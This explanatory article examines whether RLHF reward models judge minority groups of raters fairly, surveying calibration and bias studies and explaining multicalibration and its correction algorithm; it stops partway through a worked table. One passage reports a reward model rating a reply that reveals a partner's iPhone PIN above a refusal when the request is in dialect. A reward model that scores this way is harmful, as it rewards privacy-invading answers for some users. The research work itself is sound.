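# Can a reward model be reliable for every group of raters at once?

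## What would it mean for a reward model to be reliable for a group of raters?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models to turn a limited number of human judgements into a training signal for any response the language model might produce. This procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with ChatGPT. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is now one part of a longer training process in which the model also learns to imitate example answers and practises tasks whose answers a program can check.

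The people who supply the judgements, called raters or annotators, do not all want the same things from a chatbot. A reward model can predict raters well on average and still be wrong about a smaller group of them, such as older people, religious people, or people who are both. Multicalibration, a tool from learning theory for this kind of problem, requires a model's predicted probabilities to be right within each of many overlapping groups at once. Whether it solves the problem depends partly on what "reliable" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and a model can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

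### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers often buy comparisons from vendors who recruit the raters. Lambert describes detailed instruction documents full of corner cases, weekly deliveries, and a price of roughly $500,000 for a fairly small contract. Raters typically answer on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. Little of that detail reaches the reward model, since even developers who collected eight-point answers reduced them to a binary label before training. The chosen response may also be incorrect, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one.

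A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*, for a prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers response 1) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), which is about 0.1 if the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep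 learning theory, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. It concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

The scores are then used to train the policy, the language model that people will use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. In the notation of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β*r*) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so the policy shifts further toward high-scoring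 responses.

### What pooled training discards

Standard practice is pooled training, in which developers fit one reward model to all raters' comparisons without recording who made them. According to Halpern and colleagues, this assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one underlying truth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, however, that preference labels, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth, since raters judge under time pressure, in a cultural context and with ambiguous instructions, and two reasonable people may disagree.

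For a single comparison, the pooled model's ideal prediction is the share of raters who pick response 1. If that share is *p* and the model predicts probability *q*, the average penalty is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

When a prompt has many responses, a single score for each response generally cannot reproduce the share of raters who prefer one response to the other in every pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that the scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others reject. This may be a good way to settle disagreements, but it is a choice among voting rules, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)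 denies that pooling raters' preferences recovers any neutral "human preference".

Pooling also hides whether raters are undecided or disagree with each other. A 63% vote for response 1 could mean that each rater would choose it 63 times in 100, or that 63% of raters would always choose it and the other 37% never would. Single choices by anonymous raters cannot distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports more generally that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on modelling raters individually, observes that the average rater represented by a pooled model may not resemble anybody. Some developers discard more information by replacing the votes on each comparison with the majority's choice, which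 gives a 63% vote and a 99% vote the same label.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides some evidence about how much the missing information matters. It used a public dataset in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These disagreements cancelled out in the averages, so ranking the dataset's six language models by each pool's votes gave identical results. They may not cancel out in a reward model, which learns from the individual labels, but Jha did not train one to check. Jha also could not repeat the analysis on HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, because its makers released only aggregated scores with no record of who gave them.

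### One comparison, four kinds of rater

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, offer a helpful case. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like the chatbot to affirm their faith in reply, and others would like a secular answer about how healing takes time. (Raters can only express this preference if both kinds of answer are on offer, which is far from certain. Across the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested, four sampled responses often all leaned the same way on such values.)

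In this example, response 1 is the secular answer and response 2 is the religious one, and we sort raters by two attributes, O for older and R for religious. A group is any set of cases defined by such attributes, and its group mass is its share of all cases. Groups may overlap, so an older religious rater belongs to O, R and the group of raters who are both. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Raters | Group mass | Prefer response 1 | Preference minus pooled prediction | Model right if it always picks response 1 | Model right if it picks each cell's majority |
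|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 80% | +0.17 | 80% | 80% |
| O only | 0.2 | 60% | −0.03 | 60% | 60% |
| R only | 0.2 | 50% | −0.13 | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 0.1 | 10% | −0.53 | 10% | 90% |
| All of O | 0.3 | 43% | −0.20 | 43% | 70% |
| All of R | 0.3 | 37% | −0.26 | 37% | 63% |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 63% | 0 | 63% | 71% |

The pooled prediction is the average of the first four rows weighted by mass, which is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.63. This means response 1 scores about 0.53 points higher.

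That modest lead can have large effects once a policy trains on it. Suppose the policy can give only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. After training, it gives the secular answer 63% of the time with β = 1 and 93% of the time with β = 5, even though nine in ten of the older religious raters wanted the other answer.

### Accurate, calibrated or equally accurate

In one sense, a reward model is reliable if it picks the response the rater would pick. If it must make the same pick for everyone, its best choice is response 1, which is right for 63% of raters. But that choice is right for only 43% of O, 37% of R and 10% of the people in both, so a coin toss would do better for each of these groups.

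A reward model can also be reliable in the sense that its probabilities are calibrated. This means that for every probability *v* the model outputs, the predicted event happens in a fraction *v* of the cases where it outputs *v*. For example, events to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that put the probability of response 1 at 0.99 would make the same picks as the pooled model, and so have the same accuracy, but it would be far too confident.

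The pooled prediction of 0.63 is perfectly calibrated over all raters, but this is easy to achieve. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that a predictor that always outputs the average is calibrated by construction, however uninformative it is about any particular case. They also describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated for patients in general but miscalibrated for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much. Older religious raters are in a similar position, because the model gives a 63% chance to something that happens 10% of the time in their group.

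The remaining sense is equality, meaning that the model should be equally accurate for every group. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) ask for a reward model that is at once ordinal (it ranks responses correctly), cardinal (its probabilities match the strength of preference) and fair. They measure fairness with a chosen performance score, such as the average probability the model gives to the responses people preferred, and require that no two groups' scores differ by more than a tolerance τ.

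Equality differs from the other criteria because it can require making the model less accurate for some groups. Take a model that receives the rater's attributes and predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for the four cells. It is calibrated in every cell, and picking each cell's majority raises its overall accuracy to 71%, but its accuracy by cell is 80%, 60%, 50% and 90%. The R-only raters are evenly split, so no model given only these two attributes can be right about them more than half the time. The only way to equalise accuracy is to lower it for everyone else, for example by tossing a coin, which would give 50% in every cell. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that perfect fairness is often infeasible, which is why they allow a tolerance.

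A reward model may be less accurate for some groups because their members disagree more with each other, so unequal accuracy alone doesn't show that the model has made an error. A calibration gap within a group is better evidence of error, because it means the model's predicted probabilities are wrong for that group on average.

### Groups of raters and groups of contexts

Researchers also use the word "group" for sets of prompts and responses, regardless of who is judging. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that stand in for human raters, and it groups comparisons by whether a particular response comes first, is the longer of the two, or comes from the same family of models as the judge. Comparisons could also be grouped by topic or language. The paper sorts a group's cases into bands of confidence and defines the judge's bias on that group as the largest gap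 in any band between average prediction and average outcome. The same definition works for groups of raters. The pooled prediction above has only one band, and its bias is 0.20 for O, 0.26 for R and 0.53 for both.

Whether a group is defined by the text or by the rater matters considerably, though, when repairing the model. A rater-blind model, which receives only the prompt and responses, can learn to correct its errors on long responses because length is visible in the text. But the text usually doesn't show whether the rater is religious. The same comparison can fall inside group R when one person judges it and outside when another does, and a rater-blind model must give the same probability for both. Only a rater-aware model, which also receives attributes of the rater, can give different probabilities. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) allows groups of raters to be defined by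 one demographic attribute or several in combination. A group can also be defined by both the rater and the text, as with religious raters judging prompts about bereavement.

### What the labels are for

Whether the model ought to match the older religious raters' preference for response 2 depends on why the developer asked for their ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have.

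Raters may be an extension of the developer, applying its judgement to cases it has no time to look at. Coyne sees the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters, they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this reading, if OpenAI would have preferred the secular answer, raters who chose the religious one made a mistake, and a reward model that mispredicts their choice is no worse for it.

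Raters may instead supply evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a drug, groups that vote 80% and 10% cannot both be mostly right, and pooling their votes may be a sensible way to find the answer. But Coyne notes that people in a particular social position can sometimes see a harm that outsiders miss, in which case the minority's votes may be the informative ones. If the evidence is about what the community prefers, the developer wants to know how the community is split, and a majority label discards that information.

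Raters may instead have authority, as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the people the system will affect. Coyne thinks this requires at least a random or representative sample, and a developer willing to be bound by the result. On this reading, a group's dissent is a legitimate vote, and predicting it perfectly does not determine how much weight it should carry. Coyne suggests that the evidence and authority readings may both call for giving extra weight to a minority group's judgements, while the extension reading probably would not.

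## Do reward models that are accurate overall misjudge minority raters?

A reward model can be accurate overall and still misjudge a minority of raters. If a group makes 10% of the comparisons, like the older religious raters in the example above, a model could be wrong about every one of that group's comparisons and still pick the rater's preferred response 90% of the time.

More generally, suppose overall accuracy is *A* and the group's mass is *g*. Errors make up a share 1 − *A* of all comparisons, and in the worst case as many as possible fall inside the group. The group's accuracy is then

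1 − (1 − *A*) / *g*

or zero if there are more errors than the group has comparisons.

| Group mass | Group's worst case if the model is 90% accurate overall | Group's worst case if the model is 64% accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 55% |

The 64% is a realistic figure for a varied set of raters. In *PEBS*, a reward model with seven billion parameters reached 64% accuracy on the choices of people who contributed nothing to its training data. At that level, the model could be wrong about every choice made by a group with a mass of 0.36. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as a coin toss only for groups with a mass of at least 0.72.

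These worst cases are unlikely. A rater-blind model gets all of a group's comparisons wrong only if the group's members always choose the response the model scores lower, and most people presumably prefer a clear, correct answer to a garbled one. The actual shortfall has to be measured, and it could have two causes. A group may want different responses from everyone else, as the religious raters did. Or its members may write prompts unlike those in the training data, so the model scores the responses inaccurately even though the members' preferences are ordinary.

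### Accuracy on real preference data

Measuring a reward model's accuracy for each group requires knowing who made each comparison. The best-known public dataset with this information is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. About 1,400 people wrote their own prompts to chatbots, some on any subject and others on their values or controversial topics. In the first turn, each person usually saw responses from several of 21 language models, scored each response from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they scored highest. The dataset contains 8,000 conversations and about 57,900 pairs of responses with a known preference, along with each person's age, education, ethnicity, religion and other details.

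PRISM's raters are more varied than most, but they don't represent the world's population. Around 65% are white, and four in five live in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, criticises PRISM for this Western tilt and for a lack of diversity in values. The scores are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only large gaps, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is, but no reward model could predict both scores in such a pair.

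Zhang and colleagues released a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with the paper that supplied the bereavement example. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether two groups judge the same responses differently. This is difficult in PRISM because people wrote their own prompts.

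Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, come closest to measuring how well reward models predict different groups in these datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reward model 25 times, leaving out a different fifth of the raters each time. This let them compare the probability the model gave a person's preferred response when that person's comparisons were in the training data and when they were not. They used a second, smaller model to estimate how much each of many features contributed to the reward model's performance, including response length, the language model that wrote the responses and the rater's attributes.

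On PRISM, rater attributes made little difference. The identity of the language model that wrote each response mattered most, because the reward models had learned to favour the style of popular chatbots. But on the English part of Community Alignment, which covers 770 people in India and the United States, performance on unseen comparisons fell sharply for raters who had at most completed secondary school, about 14% of the total. The reward models never received anyone's education level, so any information about it had to come from the prompts and responses.

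Pooled accuracy seems to hide this failure. The reward models got about 69% of unseen comparisons right overall, and the less educated group was too small to lower that figure much. Roughly four-fifths of the group remained in the training data each time, so a lack of representation there is not an obvious explanation.

But education may not be the cause. Nearly all the less educated raters joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues added to reach more such people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, and they regard the recruitment wave as the most significant difference. Some feature of the second wave could have changed the comparisons. Rater attributes alone explained only 3% of the variation in performance on unseen comparisons. The reward models had only one billion parameters, but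 a partial repeat on PRISM with three billion gave similar results.

### Whose opinions do the scores resemble?

Elle examined whose opinions reward models would reflect if given a survey. The study compared the opinions reflected in seven open models (Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, Ultra and three from the OpenAssistant project) with people's opinions in two datasets. OpinionQA contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers broken down into 60 American demographic groups. PRISM supplied 27,172 turns of conversation.

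The method gives the reward model a question with one of its possible answers and records the score, then repeats this for every answer. An exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities, in the same way that Bradley–Terry does for two responses. Elle then measures how far these probabilities are from the shares of a group who chose each answer. The result, called alignment, is

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) / (largest possible distance)

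averaged over all questions. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete mismatch.

For a question with two answers, the alignment measure used on OpinionQA is one minus the gap between the probability the model gives an answer and the share of the group that chose it. The pooled model gives the secular answer in the bereavement comparison a probability of 63%. If that comparison were a survey question, the model's alignment would be 0.83 with the raters who are neither older nor religious, 80% of whom preferred the secular answer, and 0.47 with the older religious raters, 10% of whom did.

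The choice of reward model had the largest effect on alignment. Across all PRISM respondents, alignment ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models. These numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on how widely a model spreads its scores as well as on which answers it favours. Under the OpinionQA measure, a model that gave every answer the same score would have an alignment of at least 0.5 on any two-answer question, even though it favoured neither answer.

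On OpinionQA, the seven models tended to match the opinions of the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship). The correlation was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and lowest for citizens and non-citizens, at 0.05. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. If this pattern holds more widely, a developer could not help the badly matched groups just by switching to another reward model.

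On PRISM, however, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from only 0.08 to 0.66. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups answered different questions, which may have obscured the pattern. There is also a problem with one of Elle's significance tests, a Friedman test, which checks whether rankings differ by more than chance. The main text gives a statistic of 295.7 for differences between groups on OpinionQA, but the appendix gives 295.73 for differences between reward models on PRISM. Two such different tests are unlikely to produce the same number, so one description is probably wrong, but the paper doesn't show which.

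Elle and Verhoeven and colleagues also seem to disagree about education. Less educated Southerners were among the best-matched groups in one study, while less educated raters were the worst-predicted group in the other. Both findings could be true, because matching people's survey answers is different from predicting which chatbot response they will choose, and over half of the Community Alignment raters were in India. Neither study is enough to conclude that reward models in general favour or neglect people with little schooling.

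Elle tested whether reward models predict a group's preferences better when the prompt identifies the group. The prompt included a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question whose answer revealed the group. These additions had statistically detectable but small effects, with sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without them. This may be weak evidence about models trained to use information about raters. The seven models Elle tested had learned from comparisons that carried no such information, so they had little opportunity to learn what a biography implies about someone's preferences.

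The models are also old, dating from about 2023, and Elle collected most of the results in 2024. More importantly, a reward model can resemble a group's survey opinions and still mispredict which responses its members choose, because those choices also depend on length, tone and correctness.

### People who often disagree with other raters

Besides belonging to a demographic minority, people can also be in the minority because they often judge things differently from others, whatever their age or religion. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether algorithms predict such people less well. Perspectivist models try to predict each person's own rating of a text instead of a single correct label. The study ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, sentiment and hatefulness.

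For each rater, the researchers calculated how often other people rated the same text differently and what share of texts the rater had left unrated. They then estimated how these two measures related to prediction error, comparing raters only within the same dataset and algorithm. They defined error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range.

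| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other raters | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Share of texts left unrated | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, the first coefficient means that squared error rises by 250. If the typical error were 20 points, this would increase it to about 25. The second coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.158).

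Part of the first result is almost inevitable, because some of the algorithms predict averages and so must do worse for people far from the average. But the relationship persisted when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out each family of algorithms in turn, including the ones that predict averages, so it also affects methods designed to learn individual habits.

A harder problem is that the study cannot separate people who consistently hold an unusual view from careless raters who click at random. Careless raters will also disagree with other people often, and no algorithm could predict their ratings well. The second result also doesn't prove that collecting more labels from dissenters would be useless, because the researchers compared people who had chosen to give many or few ratings and did not test what happens when the same person gives more.

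In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied disputed texts rather than dissenting people. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on the majority label and another on the proportions of raters who chose each label. A third had a separate output for each of 106 frequent raters, and they averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

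| Classifier trained on | Overall accuracy | Posts where all three raters agreed | Disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69% | 80% | 58% |
| Proportions | 69% | 80% | 58% |
| Individual raters | 69% | 83% | 55% |

The overall figure therefore hid a gap of 22 to 28 points. On disputed posts, about 30% of predictions matched the label of a rater in the minority. Raters often disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech, and misreading doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Crowdworkers had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 73% of pairs who disagreed about this boundary, the highlights overlapped substantially.

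Much of the gap may still be unavoidable. If 60% of all potential raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, then when three of them split two to one, the majority will say "hateful" only 60% of the time. Even a classifier that predicted the true split exactly could match the majority label on only 60% of such posts, about what the actual classifiers achieved. A similar limit applies to the R-only raters, who were evenly divided, so no model could be right about more than half of them. Low accuracy on disputed posts is therefore a poor test of whether a model is biased against a minority.

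The confidence figures are better evidence of a problem. When the classifier trained on majority labels misclassified posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, it gave its answers an average probability of 0.71. The average was 0.65 for the classifier trained on proportions and 0.50 for the one trained on individual raters' labels. These figures cover only the errors, so they aren't a full test of calibration, but they suggest that replacing votes with the majority's choice makes a model overconfident. Some reward-model developers also reduce their comparisons to the majority's choice, as the previous section explained.

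Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that reward models have this problem too, but they tested only moderation classifiers. HateXplain doesn't record raters' demographics, so they couldn't tell which people end up in the minority. They suggest repeating the work on reward models and on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations that does record demographics. Results from Verhoeven and colleagues hint at what such work might find. On PRISM, their reward models did only moderately well on comparisons where a response took a side on a politically charged topic, even when those comparisons were in the training data. They think this is because different users preferred different sides.

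### Bias against people and dialects in the text

Other studies are about the people or language that appear in prompts and responses, though they can be mistaken for studies of minority raters. A reward model could treat every dialect equally and still mispredict the ratings of religious raters. It could also predict every group's ratings well because it had learned the groups' shared prejudice against a dialect.

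In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and used software to rewrite the prompts and responses in the dialect. They then checked whether each model still preferred the response that the benchmark marked as better.

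All 17 models became less accurate, by an average of four percentage points and at most seven, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in mainstream English, but scored a response that gave the PIN higher when the request was in the dialect, with "is" missing from the question. The models also scored mainstream responses above dialect ones when the prompt was in the dialect, so a policy trained on them would learn to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English.

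This result is less certain for real speech. The rewriting software follows fixed rules, and people who speak the dialect had rated one component's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written or spoken the dialect version. On these pairs, nine models scored the dialect higher and six scored mainstream English higher. Most of the texts were tweets with no prompt, unlike a reward model's usual input, but the contrast suggests that awkward rewriting may explain some of the original result.

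The study also doesn't establish what speakers of the dialect want. It reused the benchmark's labels on the assumption that rewriting doesn't change which response is better. That seems reasonable for the iPhone example, but not for the question of which dialect a chatbot should use. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. A reward model that prefers mainstream responses might be correctly predicting what some of those speakers prefer.

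Elle gave the reward models sentences that either repeated or contradicted a stereotype. Some models preferred the stereotyped version and others did not. Telling the models the user's demographic group made two of them more likely to reward stereotypes.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, report that all eight reward models they examined were unfair to demographic groups. The groups, however, were eight academic fields: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. For each field, they took 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had the reward models score the paper's own abstract. They considered a model fair if its average score was the same in every field. For every model, the average scores of at least 23 of the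 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

It is hard to see how a gap in average scores between fields could harm anyone. Bradley–Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so it gives no meaning to the difference between a physics abstract's score and an economics abstract's. The study's main measure of unfairness, the largest gap between fields divided by the average score, also depends on where zero falls on the scale. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the overall average. Adding ten points to every score would reduce it to 17% without changing any preference. Song and colleagues found that two of the highest-ranked reward models had the smallest gaps on this measure, but that result could depend on each model's zero point. Nobody in the study chose between responses, so the study cannot show whether reward models predict raters accurately.

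*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) distinguishes harmless from harmful differences in score. Its experiment changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt, and the reward model scored the same response about 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This constant advantage doesn't affect training with GRPO, a common algorithm for training policies, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. This does affect training, because it rewards the policy for answering the two groups differently.

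### How much of this concerns reward models and real preferences?

Very little of the evidence comes from testing reward models on the choices of real raters whose attributes are known. Verhoeven and colleagues ran such a test and found one large difference between groups, which may be due to recruitment. Elle and Mire and colleagues also tested reward models, but Elle compared distributions of opinion, and Mire and colleagues relied on labels carried over from another dialect. Lowmanstone and colleagues and Muhumuza and colleagues used real people's judgements but tested other kinds of model. Reward models plausibly misjudge some minority raters, especially where opinions differ, but these studies don't establish how often or by how much.

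Even the Community Alignment result does not show that the model's probabilities were wrong for less educated raters. Verhoeven and colleagues measured the average probability the model gave to the preferred response. Like accuracy, this average can be lower for a group simply because its members disagree more with each other. Finding an error would require checking calibration within the group.

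PRISM already has enough data to do this for some groups. Black raters made 7.6% of its comparisons, or about 4,400. If these were independent, the standard error of the model's accuracy for the group would be less than one percentage point, but the true uncertainty is larger because individual raters made many comparisons each. Raters with only basic English made 0.3%, or about 170, which would give a standard error of nearly four points on the same assumption. There are perhaps four or five people in this group, so a large gap might just reflect their individual tastes.

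## What does multicalibration guarantee, and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration requires a reward model's predictions to be calibrated for every specified group of raters at once, even when the groups overlap, and there is an algorithm for achieving this. Correcting one group at a time may not be enough. If predictions were too high for older raters, a developer could lower them for that group until the gap closed, but this can make predictions less accurate for another group that includes some of the same raters.

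### Why not repair each group separately?

In the bereavement comparison, the pooled model gives the secular answer a 63% chance of being preferred, but 43% of older raters and 37% of religious raters actually prefer it. Suppose the model is rater-aware, so it can make different predictions for different people, and the developer fits a separate correction for each group. The prediction becomes 43% for older raters and 37% for religious raters. An older religious rater then has two predictions, and neither is close to the 10% of such raters who prefer the secular answer.

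The developer could instead make the corrections in turn. Lowering the prediction for older raters to 0.433 fixes O. Religious raters now have an average prediction of 0.564 and a true share of 0.367, so the developer lowers all their predictions by 0.198. That fixes R, but some religious raters are also older, so the average prediction for O falls to 0.367, which is 0.066 too low.

Another option is to divide the raters into cells that don't overlap, one for each combination of attributes, and predict each cell's average. This works well for two attributes, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a list of *k* groups can create up to 2^*k* cells. Twenty groups could create over a million cells, most of them with few comparisons or none. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, adds that some collections of groups are too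 large to list, such as all groups that small decision trees could describe.

### The definitions

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness for algorithms that predict things like loan repayment. They began with a weaker requirement, now usually called multiaccuracy. A model satisfies it with tolerance α if, for every group on a chosen list,

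|average prediction in the group − average outcome in the group| ≤ α

For a reward model, the outcome is 1 if the rater prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise.

Multiaccuracy allows some very bad predictions. Take a group whose members are all equally likely to choose either response. A model that predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half has the right average, yet every prediction is wrong. Multicalibration prevents this by checking each predicted value separately. For every listed group and every value *v* that the model outputs,

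|*v* − average outcome among the group's members who receive prediction *v*| ≤ α

The original definition allows exceptions to this rule for up to a fraction α of each group, because the model may predict some values for very few people.

Recent work combines the errors into one number. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, define the multicalibration error of a model *p* as

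max over groups *g* of Σ_*v* |E[*g*(*X*) · 1{*p*(*X*) = *v*} · (*v* − *Y*)]|

Here *X* is a case, *Y* is its outcome, and E is the average over all cases. The function *g*(*X*) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and 1{*p*(*X*) = *v*} is 1 when the model predicts *v* and 0 otherwise. Each term is the fraction of all cases that are in the group and receive prediction *v*, multiplied by the gap between *v* and their average outcome. The pooled model always predicts 0.63, so its error is 0 for everyone together, 0.3 × 0.197 = 0.059 for O and 0.3 × 0.263 = 0.079 for R. If these are the listed groups, its multicalibration error is the largest of these errors, 0.079.

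Adding up the terms catches errors that checking each term separately could miss. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warned that a model could spread its predictions over a great many values, each given to a handful of people. Every term would be tiny, but the sum would still be large. Multicalibration also implies multiaccuracy, because the sum of absolute errors is at least as large as the group's average error, where overestimates at one value can cancel underestimates at another.

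Weighting the error by a group's mass makes the guarantee weaker for smaller groups. *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* (Kanade, 2026) shows that if the weighted error is at most τ, a group's average prediction can be wrong by as much as τ divided by its mass. If τ is 0.01, the limit is 0.033 for O, which has a mass of 0.3, and 0.1 for a listed group with a mass of 0.1. For a mass of 0.01 the limit is 1, which is effectively no limit. The original definition measures the gap within each group, so its guarantee doesn't weaken for smaller groups, but its accompanying algorithm covers only groups above a minimum size.

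Multicalibration can also be understood by comparing the raters' real choices with simulated ones, drawn at random from the model's probabilities. As Gopalan and Hu explain, a model is multicalibrated if nobody could tell the two apart by looking only at the predictions, the choices and who belongs to any one listed group.

### The correction algorithm

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeatedly looks for a violation and fixes it:

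1. Start with any model, and sort its predictions into narrow bands so that each band contains a reasonable number of cases.
2. Choose a listed group and a band. The group's members whose predictions lie in that band form a slice. Skip the slice if it is very small.
3. Compare the slice's average outcome with its average prediction. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift the slice's predictions by the difference.
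4. Repeat until no slice needs correcting.

It isn't obvious that this will ever stop, because correcting one group can spoil another, as happened above. The proof that it does stop relies on squared error, the average of (*Y* − prediction)². Take a slice of mass *m* with prediction *v* and average outcome *ȳ*, and let *a* = *ȳ* − *v* be the gap. Within the slice,

average of (*Y* − *v*)² = average of (*Y* − *ȳ*)² + *a*²

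The cross term, 2*a* times the average of *Y* − *ȳ*, is zero because that average is zero. Changing the prediction from *v* to *ȳ* removes the *a*² and does not change any prediction outside the slice, so the squared error over all cases falls by exactly *m* × *a*².

If the algorithm ignores gaps smaller than 0.1 and slices with a mass below 0.1, each correction lowers the squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Squared error can't go below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

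Adding groups makes the search longer, but it doesn't raise the limit on how many corrections the algorithm can make. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this limit to show that the finished model is not much more complicated than the groups, since it consists of the starting model and a limited number of corrections.

### A worked example

Suppose the list contains everyone, O and R. The pooled model's squared error is 0.233. Disagreement between raters in the same cell accounts for 0.187 of this, and no model given only these two attributes could remove it. The other 0.046 is excess error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the true share in each cell.

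| Slice corrected | Raters in it | Mass | Prediction | Excess squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.63 for all | 0.0461 |
| O at 0.63 | All older raters | 0.3 | 0.63 → 0.433 | 0.0345 |
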